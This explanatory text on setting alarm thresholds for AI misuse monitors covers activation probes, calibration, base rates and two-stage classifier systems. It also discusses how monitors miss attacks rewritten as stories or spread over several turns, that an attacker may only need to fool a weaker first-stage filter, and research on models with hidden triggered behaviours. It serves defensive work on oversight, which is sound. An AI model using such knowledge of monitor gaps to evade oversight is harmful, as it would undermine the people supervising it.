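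## Setting a cutoff from evidence of harm

Operators can also use labels to set the cutoff, by placing it between the scores of transcripts that reviewers judged harmful and the scores of those they judged harmless. Other absolute cutoffs are based on how serious each kind of mistake would be, a calibrated probability of harm, reviewers' opinions of borderline transcripts, or experiments on how a feature changes the model's behaviour. Most operators have few real harmful cases to support any of these methods.

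### Halfway between two groups

The simplest rule puts the cutoff halfway between the two groups' average scores. Mishra and colleagues used this rule for one of their probes for correct medical answers, whose direction runs from the average activation on wrong answers to the average on right ones. The midpoint gives the fewest errors if the groups are the same size and their scores form bell curves of the same width. Otherwise, it can misclassify one group much more often than the other. For example, if both groups' scores form bell curves, with harmless scores averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and harmful scores averaging 4 with a standard deviation of 3, the midpoint of 2 flags only 2% of harmless texts but misses 25% of harmful ones.

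A different midpoint rule comes from research on fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French when a prompt contains a secret marker. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes such a model describe its behaviour in English. If the training pushes too hard, the model answers in French instead of describing the habit. To prevent this, they found a direction in activation space that separates describing a behaviour from performing it. They penalise the model during training whenever its score along that direction falls below a cutoff:

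τ = ½ (*P*₉₉ + *Q*₁)

Here *P*₉₉ is the 99th percentile of scores for 97 French answers, and *Q*₁ is the 1st percentile of scores for 18 English descriptions. The cutoff guides training rather than flagging harm, but a monitor could use the same formula with harmless chats in place of the French answers and harmful chats in place of the descriptions.

At every layer, all the descriptions scored higher than all the French answers. Any cutoff between the two groups would have sorted the 115 examples correctly, so the examples don't determine which cutoff is best. With only 18 descriptions, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest score, so one odd example could move it. The formula works badly when the groups overlap. In the invented case above, the wide spread of harmful scores lowers the cutoff to about −0.33, which flags 63% of harmless texts.

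Kutsyk and Zieliński also applied the formula to a second set of examples, 168 pairs of responses that described or performed other habits, such as answering in other languages or in unusual formats. The new cutoffs differed from the originals by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model described its behaviour in clear English in 16.6% of its answers with the original cutoffs and 4.2% with the new ones. Small changes to other training settings also changed the results a lot, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, the same formula can give quite different results with a different choice of examples.

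### When the examples are too easy

Researchers often have to write harmful examples themselves or have a language model do it, and such examples can be easier to recognise than real misuse. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o. A program that only counted words could correctly sort 88.9% of these conversations into high and low stakes, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". The researchers removed the examples that relied most on such words, but one of their probes still classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

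*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested how a cutoff performs on harder examples. It set the cutoff for its probes at the 5th percentile of scores on harmful requests, so that about 95% of similar requests would be flagged. On 320 new harmful requests from the same source, the main probes detected 94% to 98%. The paper then tried 70 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. The same cutoff flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests, depending on the probe.

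Resetting the cutoff with labelled pairs still left an error rate of 23% to 33% on held-out pairs, although the harmful request scored higher than its twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. A single cutoff for all subjects can misclassify requests even when each pair is ranked correctly. If two requests about locks score 1 and 2, and two about explosives score 4 and 5, a cutoff that separates the locks requests puts both explosives requests above it.

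A monitor can't separate some harmful requests from harmless ones. Gao proves that activations computed from a text can't contain information that the text lacks. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same words, and the monitor has no other information about them, their requests get the same score. The monitor can at best estimate how often such a request comes from a burglar.

The most useful response is to collect harder examples, especially harmless ones that look harmful, and to add any real cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that training on as few as 32 examples from the target dataset noticeably improved their probes' ranking. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* splits scarce examples into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others. Every example can then help both train the final probe and set the cutoff, and no probe scores examples it was trained on.

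### From costs to a probability

A cutoff halfway between two groups ignores how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a chat has probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *C*(false), where *C*(false) is the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it is a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × *C*(miss). Flagging is at least as good when

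*p* × *C*(miss) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *C*(false)

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(miss))

For example, suppose a review costs $10 and an undetected harmful chat costs $1,000. A false alarm wastes $10. A miss costs $990 more than a correct alarm, because a correct alarm also requires a review. The operator should therefore flag any chat with at least a 10/(10 + 990) = 1% probability of harm. At 3%, the expected cost of error is $9.70 for flagging and $29.70 for ignoring. At 0.5%, it is $9.95 for flagging and $4.95 for ignoring.

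The right cutoff also depends on what the alarm does. If blocking an honest user's request costs $110 in lost business, and missing a harmful one still costs $990, the operator should block only when the probability of harm is at least 110/(110 + 990) = 10%. The same monitor could send chats for review at 1% and block them at 10%. If the score is a probability, the common default cutoff of 0.5 implies that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, which is hard to defend for serious misuse.

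With a cheap second check, the operator needs two cutoffs instead of one. Suppose a language model can recheck a chat for 10 cents and is always right. The operator should then pass a chat without a recheck if its probability of harm is below about 0.01%, flag it without a recheck if the probability is above 99%, and recheck everything in between. Real checkers make mistakes, so the middle range should be narrower. Kramár and colleagues chose such pairs of cutoffs by trying them on labelled data. When they sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

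The cutoff depends on the cost of a missed attack, which is hard to estimate. If a false alarm costs $10, an estimate of $90 for a miss gives a cutoff of 10%, while an estimate of $9,990 gives 0.1%. But every cutoff on a probability implies some ratio of costs, even if nobody has worked it out. A cutoff of 10% treats one miss as equal to nine false alarms. Managers who can't put a price on a miss may still be able to say whether they would accept nine wasted reviews to stop one attack.

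### What Google's weights mean

Kramár and colleagues put weights on error rates instead of pricing individual mistakes. They minimise

50 × *F* + 5 × *M* + 2 × *H*

divided by the sum of the weights. *F* is the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, *M* is the share of attacks missed, and *H* is the false-positive rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks. It is tempting to conclude that the team considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. That would be a mistake, because a rate says nothing about how many chats it applies to.

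If a share π of chats are attacks, the average cost per chat is

(1 − π) × *C*(false) × *F* + π × *C*(miss) × *M*

The weight on each rate is therefore a cost multiplied by how common that kind of chat is. If 50 stands for (1 − π) × *C*(false) and 5 stands for π × *C*(miss), the weights imply very different costs depending on how rare attacks are:

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm |
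|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 100,000 times |

The team gives both the rarity of attacks and tolerance for errors as reasons for its weights but doesn't separate them. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should accept these weights if 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, but reject them if 1 in 100 is.

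The weights on harmless prompts have the same ambiguity. With weights of 50 for ordinary prompts and 2 for hard requests, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt could count 25 times as much as one on a hard request, but the two count equally if hard requests make up 1 in 26 harmless prompts. The weight of 2 probably didn't affect the cutoff. The paper lists only ordinary prompts and short attacks in the data for choosing cutoffs, so hard requests counted only when the team compared finished probes.

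In practice, the rule lowers the cutoff as long as each extra percentage point of false positives detects at least ten more percentage points of attacks. The team had originally given misses a weight of 1, which required 50 more points. It changed the weight after seeing how many attacks its probes missed. These are the results for the type of probe it selected:

| Test prompts | Error rate, misses weighted 1 | Error rate, misses weighted 5 |
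|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts (false alarms) | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Hard harmless requests (false alarms) | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks (misses) | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns (misses) | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories (misses) | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The new weights roughly halved the misses on short attacks and tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. They may also have changed which of 100 trained copies of the probe the team used, so the change in cutoff may not explain the whole difference. Adjusting weights after seeing their results is reasonable, and it helps that the team published both sets. But the final weights reflect which results the team preferred, and another company with a different share of attacks among its prompts shouldn't copy them. It would do better to estimate that share and the harm from each kind of error separately.

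### Turning a score into a probability

The rule based on individual costs works only if the operator can turn a probe's score into a probability. **Platt scaling** is a standard way to do this. It takes labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen and fits two numbers, *a* and *c*, in

*p* = σ(*as* + *c*)

where *s* is the raw score and σ is the logistic function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares this with temperature scaling, which can make scores more or less extreme but has no *c* to shift them all up or down. A probe that is consistently too cautious or too alarmist needs the shift.

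Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5 and *c* = −2. A raw score of 2 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.27, whereas the logistic function alone would give 0.88. To flag every chat with at least a 1% probability of harm, the operator solves 0.5*s* − 2 = ln(0.01/0.99) and gets a cutoff of about −5.2. When *a* is positive, scaling doesn't change the ranking of chats, so it can't correct a bad ranking, but it lets the operator set the cutoff as a probability and weigh it against costs.

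Mishra and colleagues tested Platt scaling on activation probes. They sorted statements into ten bins by score and measured calibration error as the gap between each bin's average score and the share of its statements that were correct. Platt scaling reduced the average error from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it had too few examples. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style had an error above 0.05, a common upper limit for good calibration.

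That last result may be less serious than it sounds, because each test used only about 100 statements, or roughly ten per bin if they were evenly spread. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of around 0.1 by chance. The large error before scaling is real, but the test was too small to show whether scaling had fixed it.

McKenzie and colleagues found that, among conversations their probes gave a particular score, the share that GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes tended to be higher than the score. An operator who used a cutoff of 0.5 would therefore miss conversations that were more likely than not to be high-stakes. This gap varied between datasets and was especially large for social-media posts about mental health, so one correction wouldn't suit them all.

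The direction of the error also depends on the share of conversations that are high-stakes. That share was half in each test set but is far lower in ordinary traffic, where the same probes might overstate the probability unless the operator corrects for the base rate.

Other changes in traffic are harder to correct. If users start writing about different subjects, the operator can give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, explains what such corrections assume. In this case, similar texts must be as likely to be harmful as before, and the labelled set must cover all the new subjects. A criminal's new technique may well break both assumptions.

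Good calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If 1% of chats are harmful, a monitor that gives every chat a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate harmful chats from harmless ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and how well the monitor separates the two groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless).

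The shortage of harmful cases is most serious at low probabilities, where the cutoff is likely to fall once costs are considered. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 chats with a predicted probability near 1% and find ten harmful ones. This matches the prediction, but the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Platt scaling handles scarce data better than more flexible methods because it fits only two numbers, but it assumes a smooth curve. An operator should check that assumption by labelling chats near the cutoff, where an error changes decisions.

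### Asking reviewers about borderline transcripts

Panels can also help set a cutoff, as they do in Angoff's method for exams. The version for monitors described here is a proposal, and nobody appears to have reported testing it on activation scores.

The panel would first describe a transcript that only just deserves an alarm. Reviewers would then read transcripts from across the range of scores, without seeing the scores. Each reviewer would estimate the probability that a transcript meets the description, discuss the largest disagreements, and estimate again. The operator would average the estimates and put the cutoff at the score where the average reaches 50%. If transcripts that score about 2.5 average 45%, and those that score about 3.5 average 70%, a straight line between those points reaches 50% at a score of 2.7.

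The panel judges whether a transcript deserves an alarm, so its answer already takes into account the consequences of false alarms and missed harm. Reviewers can probably also recognise a 50% chance of harm better than a 1% chance. They should still read some transcripts that score far below the proposed cutoff, in case the probe gives low scores to a whole type of misuse.

Disagreement is likely to be the main problem. When pairs of researchers from McKenzie's team labelled the same conversations, they agreed on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time. On a collection of attempts to elicit harmful answers, where cultural knowledge often mattered, they agreed only 58% of the time, though that figure comes from a small sample. Members of a panel would probably disagree more, because the team had already removed ambiguous conversations, which it defined as those GPT-4o scored from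 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. Removing them gives cleaner labels for training a probe, but they are the cases that matter most for placing a cutoff.

GPT-4o agreed with the human reviewers 87% of the time, more often than the reviewers agreed with one another. A language model could therefore label far more transcripts than a panel can read. But a cutoff based on those labels would depend on what the model labels as harmful, and high agreement on clear cases doesn't show that its labels are reliable on borderline ones.

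Wrong labels are a particular problem when the cutoff is set at a low probability of harm. If reviewers mistakenly label 1% of harmless chats harmful, a group of chats with a true probability of 0.1% will appear to have a probability of about 1.1%. An operator with a 1% cutoff would then flag the whole group. Correcting these errors takes little work, because only a few low-scoring chats will be labeled harmful and a second reviewer can check each one.

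When reviewers still disagree, the operator can calculate a separate cutoff from each reviewer's estimates and count the chats that score between the lowest and highest cutoffs. If thousands of chats fall in that range, the written standard is too vague, and averaging the cutoffs would only hide that.

### What a feature does as it gets stronger

For a sparse-autoencoder feature, researchers can also get evidence by checking whether strong activations match its supposed meaning better than weak ones do, and by changing its strength to see what the model does.

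*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined strong and weak activations of four features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took roughly 1,000 pieces of text on which each feature was active and asked another model to rate how well the text matched the feature's description. Text that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, while weak activations were less specific. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and bridges, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may partly reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept, but flaws in the autoencoder that extracted the features could also produce the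 pattern.

This suggests that an operator could set a cutoff by rating texts at each activation strength and picking the lowest strength at which, say, 90% of them involve the concept. The four features were chosen for their clear meanings, so for other features this percentage may not rise as clearly with strength. It also depends on which texts the operator samples, because more of the texts at a given strength will be false positives where the concept is rare.

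Even a perfect match between feature and concept is not evidence of harm. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A high activation on one text also doesn't show whether the feature misses others. A cutoff can't flag a concept that has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest autoencoder.

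Steering, which means artificially changing a feature's strength while the model runs, gives more direct evidence about behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the model, but that value isn't a usable cutoff, because ordinary text would hardly ever reach it and the alarm would almost never go off.

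Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied the strength of 29 features. The model kept most of its general ability at moderate strengths, from −5 to 5 on the study's scale, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range. A feature's name was an unreliable guide to its effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposing abortion changed the model's answers about immigration more than a feature about immigration did.

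Anthropic concluded that a feature's effects on behaviour needn't match the contexts in which it is active. A monitor's cutoff could therefore be wrong even if it is based on a perfectly run steering experiment. The experiment measures the effect of adding the feature artificially, while the monitor responds when the text itself activates the feature along with many others.

A more relevant experiment would stay within the strengths found in real transcripts. Researchers could set a deception feature to a quarter, a half and all of its usual maximum, count how often the model deceives a user at each level, and put the cutoff where the rate starts to climb. They would need to repeat this with unrelated features to check that general disruption didn't cause the increase. This too is a proposal, and no one has reported testing it as a way to set alarms. The nearest tested example is the floor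 that Lu and colleagues chose by its effects on harmful responses, but it corrects the model's activations instead of alerting a reviewer.

Steering is most useful for monitoring the model's own conduct. It helps little in detecting malicious users, because increasing a "cyberattack" feature doesn't show whether the person asking has a harmful purpose. The operator still needs labelled requests to determine that.

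### Moving a standard between probes

A score that justifies an alarm on one probe may not justify one on another. Alfano and colleagues compared probes, which give raw scores, with language models that rate harm from 0 to 100, and each method needed its own cutoffs. Whole-number ratings also produce many ties, so a cutoff can't always flag the intended number of transcripts. When the team aimed to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless transcripts, or 38, the closest cutoff for one of the language models flagged 23.

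Multiplying a raw-score cutoff can also go wrong when the cutoff is negative. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* multiplies its main cutoff by 0.7 to get a more sensitive one. This lowers a positive cutoff, but it raises a cutoff of −2 to −1.4, making it less sensitive. The effect of a steering multiplier can also vary between layers of the same model. Kutsyk and Zieliński added the same type of behaviour direction at different layers. Multipliers of 1.5 at layer 26 and 3 at layer 24 both caused moderate numbers of French answers, while a multiplier of 2 at layer 28 caused many more.

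The operator can avoid these problems by keeping the same standard for every probe and letting the score cutoff vary. The rule "review any chat with at least a 1% probability of harm" can apply to every probe, even if it means a score of −5.2 on one and 61 on another. To find the cutoff for a new probe, the operator has to run it on the same labelled transcripts. The labels are the expensive part, but they can be reused as long as the definition of harm stays the same.

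## Working out how many alarms will be false

Suppose a service handles 10 million transcripts a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% flags 80 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless transcripts, so reviewers read about 1,250 alarms for every real case they find.

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, follows from Bayes' rule:

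precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the base rate, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. All three are measured per transcript, because per-token rates compound over a transcript. π*D* is the share of transcripts that raise true alarms, and (1 − π)*F* is the share that raise false ones. In this case they are 0.0008% and about 1%, so precision is about 0.08%.

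A false-positive rate of 0.05% would cut the false alarms to about 5,000 a day and raise precision to 1.6%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.0008%, or 8 harmless transcripts in a million. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 375,000 harmless transcripts. If the operator drew that many from live traffic without checking them, about four would be harmful, enough to push the cutoff up.

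Those figures keep the detection rate at 80%, but raising the cutoff on a given monitor loses real cases too. Suppose harmless and harmful scores form bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that the monitor detects 80% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC is then about 0.99, which most papers would call excellent. This is what happens as the operator raises the cutoff:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
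|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 45 | 0.9% |
| 0.0048% | 480 | 23 | 4.6% |
| 0.00004% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

To make a flag as likely to be right as wrong by changing only the cutoff, the operator would have to miss 96 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Real scores don't follow bell curves this far from the average, so the exact numbers mean little. But whenever the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts overlap, raising the cutoff to reduce false alarms also means missing more harmful transcripts.

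### When guessing "harmless" is more accurate

Clinical psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they used questionnaires to look for rare conditions. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that such a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than guessing from the base rate alone.

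For a rare condition that rival is hard to beat. A "monitor" that never raises an alarm makes 100 mistakes a day in the worked case and is right 99.999% of the time. The real monitor, at a false-positive rate of 1%, makes about 100,000. Raising alarms reduces the total number of mistakes only if it adds more true alarms than false ones:

π*D* > (1 − π)*F*

This is the same as requiring precision above 50%, so the break-even false-positive rate is again about 0.0008%.

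Even at less extreme base rates, a cutoff can be less accurate than always guessing the more common answer. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45%, a cutoff of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for guessing. At a base rate of 16%, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for guessing. Raising the cutoff to 100 only made the scale as accurate as guessing.

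Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether a test was worth using. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed colleagues treating a sign's detection rate as if it were its precision. In the worked case, this would mean taking the precision to be 80% when it is 0.08%.

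Doctors make the same mistake with mammograms. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives an example in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 9.6%. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. The mammogram's false-positive rate is almost ten times the monitor's, but this precision is nearly a hundred times as high, because cancer is a thousand times as common among these women as harm is among the transcripts.

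### Cheap reviews and catastrophic misses

Meehl and Rosen's comparison counts a wasted review and a missed attack as equal errors, which few operators would accept. Under the cost rule for setting cutoffs, low precision is fine when reviews are cheap and a miss is a catastrophe. If a review costs $10 and an undetected harmful transcript costs $1,000, reviewing the flags from the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate costs about $1 million a day and prevents only $80,000 of harm. If an undetected harmful transcript costs $1 million, the same reviews prevent $80 million of harm.

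Vrieze works through a medical example with invented values for harm. A patient has a plan for suicide but denies intending to carry it out, and about 1% of such patients go on to kill themselves. If a death counts as 1,000 and an unnecessary hospital stay as 1, the expected harm is 10 for sending the patient home and 0.99 for admission, so admission is the better choice even though 99 of 100 stays are unnecessary. If the values are instead 225 and 100, the expected harms are 2.25 and 99, and sending the patient home is better.

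But this reply assumes that the people who read the alarms keep finding the real ones, which is doubtful when 1,250 out of 1,251 are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson examined this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. The example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, where the computers log a million records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000, close to that in the worked case.

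With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, precision is about 67%. Lowering detection to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. The false alarm rate matters far more. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, precision is about 2% even with perfect detection.

Since ten records make one event, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means only about 100 false alarms a day at this site. A security officer could in principle investigate them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring. He cited research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Nobody had done such experiments on intrusion detection, so applying the 50% figure there was an extrapolation. Still, it seems unwise to assume reviewers will be as alert at the thousandth false alarm as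 at the first. If they recognise only half of the real attacks that a monitor flags, a monitor that detects 80% of attacks leads to action on only 40%.

Axelsson also compared anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, with signature detectors, which flag known kinds of attack. An anomaly detector resembles a monitor with a norm-referenced cutoff. In the published tests, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000, while the best signature detector came close to the target. The anomaly results came from only one study, though, and the signature detectors did much worse on previously unseen attacks.

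### The same score in different traffic

Vrieze compares two clinics that use the same test, which detects 87.5% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 10%. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a positive result means an 8% chance of having it. Where 25% have it, the same result means a 74% chance. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability of harm (or disease) divided by the probability of its absence:

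odds after the result = odds before × *D*/*F*

The ratio *D*/*F*, here 8.75, is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a positive result favours disease, and it is the same in both clinics. For an exact score, the likelihood ratio is how common that score is among harmful transcripts divided by how common it is among harmless ones.

This matters for any monitor whose developers calibrated it on an artificial mix. Suppose a share π₀ of the calibration data was harmful and a share π₁ of live traffic is. The operator can correct the odds by removing the old base rate and putting in the new one:

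live odds = calibrated odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If half the calibration data was harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that a transcript from that mix is harmful. In the worked case, the correction divides those odds by 99,999, so the probability of harm in live traffic is about 0.1%. A live transcript needs a score of about 0.999 to have even a 1% chance of being harmful.

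As a result, the raw cutoff rises sharply. In the earlier Platt scaling example, the calibrated probability was σ(0.5*s* − 2), and a 1% probability of harm corresponded to a raw score of −5.2. If half the labelled examples used for that fit were harmful, the correction subtracts ln 99,999, or about 11.5, inside the brackets. The cutoff for a live probability of 1% then rises to 17.8. If attacks became ten times as common, it would fall to 13.2.

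An absolute cutoff expressed as a probability therefore also depends on a population, through the base rate. When a wave of attacks begins, a cutoff set at a percentile of all traffic rises, while the probability cutoff falls and makes the monitor more sensitive, provided somebody notices the wave and updates π₁.

The correction works only if harmful and harmless transcripts each score in live use much as they did in the calibration data. It also depends on the accuracy of the calibration curve at scores where harmless examples are very scarce. At a balanced-mix probability of 0.999, there is about one harmless example for every thousand harmful ones, so a labelled set of ordinary size may contain none near the cutoff. The probability entered into the formula may therefore be little better than a guess, even though the formula itself is exact.

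### A second check on flagged transcripts

The usual remedy for low precision is to run a slower, more accurate check on whatever the monitor flags. Suppose a language model rereads the 100,079 flagged transcripts in the worked case, and it detects 90% of the harmful ones and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, which raises precision from 0.08% to 6.7%. Another check of the same quality would raise it to about 87%.

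This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A harmless question about nerve agents may well trigger both for the same reason. If the language model flags 20% of the harmless transcripts that the probe wrongly flagged, 20,000 false alarms remain and precision is about 0.4%. If it makes all the same mistakes as the probe, it removes no false alarms. Vrieze warns that independent tests are rare, and that the correlation between two tests can differ between people with the disease and people without it.

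*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system tested at Anthropic. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a cutoff, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In December 2025 the system ran on live traffic in shadow mode, scoring queries without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final flag rate was 0.05%. An earlier Anthropic system had a reported refusal rate of 0.38%.

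At 10 million transcripts a day, those rates would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. So many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an escalation takes only a little computation and the user never notices it.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the two-stage design achieved. The team also rebuilt the older kind of system with newer parts, and put two intermediate designs into production:

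| System | Share of production queries refused | Computing cost compared with the rebuilt older system |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt system. The final system refused more queries than either intermediate design, but it was far cheaper, and red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

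The two middle rows also give a rough idea of how correlated the errors are. The team set the cutoff of the larger classifier in each design so that it alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the two-stage version, the small classifier saved a lot of computation by keeping about 90% of traffic from reaching the larger one. If its errors had been independent of the larger classifier's, it would also have removed about 90% of the false alarms, leaving a refusal rate of around 0.004%. The actual rate was 0.036%, hardly lower than with one classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the larger classifier in the two-stage system came from a newer model and some of the refused queries may have been real attacks. But it suggests that the small classifier also flags nearly all the harmless queries that the larger one flags.

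Probes may do better than a small classifier here because they use different information. On attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence about missed attacks, but precision depends mostly on harmless traffic, where the correlation could be quite different.

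### What the first stage never passes on

A second check can't recover an attack that the first one missed, so if the probe in the worked case detects 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, the full system can detect at most 80. In their earlier experiments, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treated anything the first stage passed as harmless, and they point out that an attacker then needs to fool only the weaker model. However, they found that two stages sometimes ranked test prompts better than the strong classifier alone. They think this happened because the two models made different mistakes, so a lenient first cutoff screened out many more false alarms than real attacks. They caution that this gain may disappear when attackers target the first stage.

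It is sensible to set the first cutoff low and leave most of the rejecting to the second stage. For its version with a small and a larger classifier, *Constitutional Classifiers++* used labelled examples to set the first cutoff and a baseline of ordinary conversations to set the second. The small classifier had to flag the vast majority of known red-team attacks, regardless of the effect on ordinary traffic, which kept the detection rate high. To limit false alarms, the larger classifier could flag only 0.1% of WildChat by itself.

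With harm this rare, the upper of the two cutoffs that Kramár and colleagues used needs special care, because alarms above it skip the language model's check. If just 0.01% of harmless transcripts exceed it, the worked case has 1,000 false alarms a day that the language model cannot remove. An operator could avoid this by sending these transcripts to the language model too, which takes little extra compute when so few score that high.

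### Flag rates and false-positive rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* defines its 0.05% as the share of all queries refused. The company's summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Strictly, these are different quantities. The flag rate *A* includes true alarms as well as false ones:

*A* = π*D* + (1 − π)*F*

When harm is rare enough, the flag rate is almost equal to the false-positive rate. With the worked case's base rate and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the flag rate is 0.0508%. Operators like the flag rate because they can measure it on live traffic without labelling anything. When harm is more common, the two rates can differ substantially. If 1 in 2,000 queries were harmful and the system detected 80% of them, true alarms would account for 0.04 percentage points of a 0.05% flag rate, and the false-positive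 rate would be only 0.01%.

The flag rate overstates the rate of false alarms by exactly the share of alarms that are true. It can therefore stand in for the false-positive rate only when precision is low, meaning that nearly all alarms are false. That is probably the case for Anthropic's system, since people seeking help with weapons of mass destruction must be a very small part of its traffic. If so, most refused queries are harmless. A refusal rate of 1 in 2,000 may still be acceptable, but the low rate is not evidence that the refused queries should have been refused.

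### Review capacity and repeat alarms

When people do the second check, the cutoff often depends on how many reviewers there are. Suppose a team can read 500 transcripts a day. With the bell-curve monitor from the table above, it should set the cutoff at a false-positive rate of about 0.0048%, which will catch about 23 of the 100 harmful transcripts. If it kept the looser cutoff and read 500 of the 100,079 alarms at random, it would find one harmful transcript about every two and a half days. Reading the highest scores first is better, but the operator should report the 77 misses along with the workload, because staffing determined both.

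Counting alarms by user is a second way to get more information from them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when few users are hackers, a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be innocent than not. Ignoring alarms would make the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to them.

Waiting for several alarms from the same user before investigating can raise precision. Suppose the 10 million transcripts come from 100,000 users who send 100 each, and all the harmful ones come from ten attackers who send ten each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent user sets off an average of one false alarm a day, while an attacker sets off about nine alarms in total. If the operator investigates only users with at least seven alarms in a day, and false alarms occur at random, it will investigate nine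 of the ten attackers and about seven innocent users. Precision rises from 0.08% of flagged transcripts to more than half of investigated users, without any change to the monitor or its cutoff.

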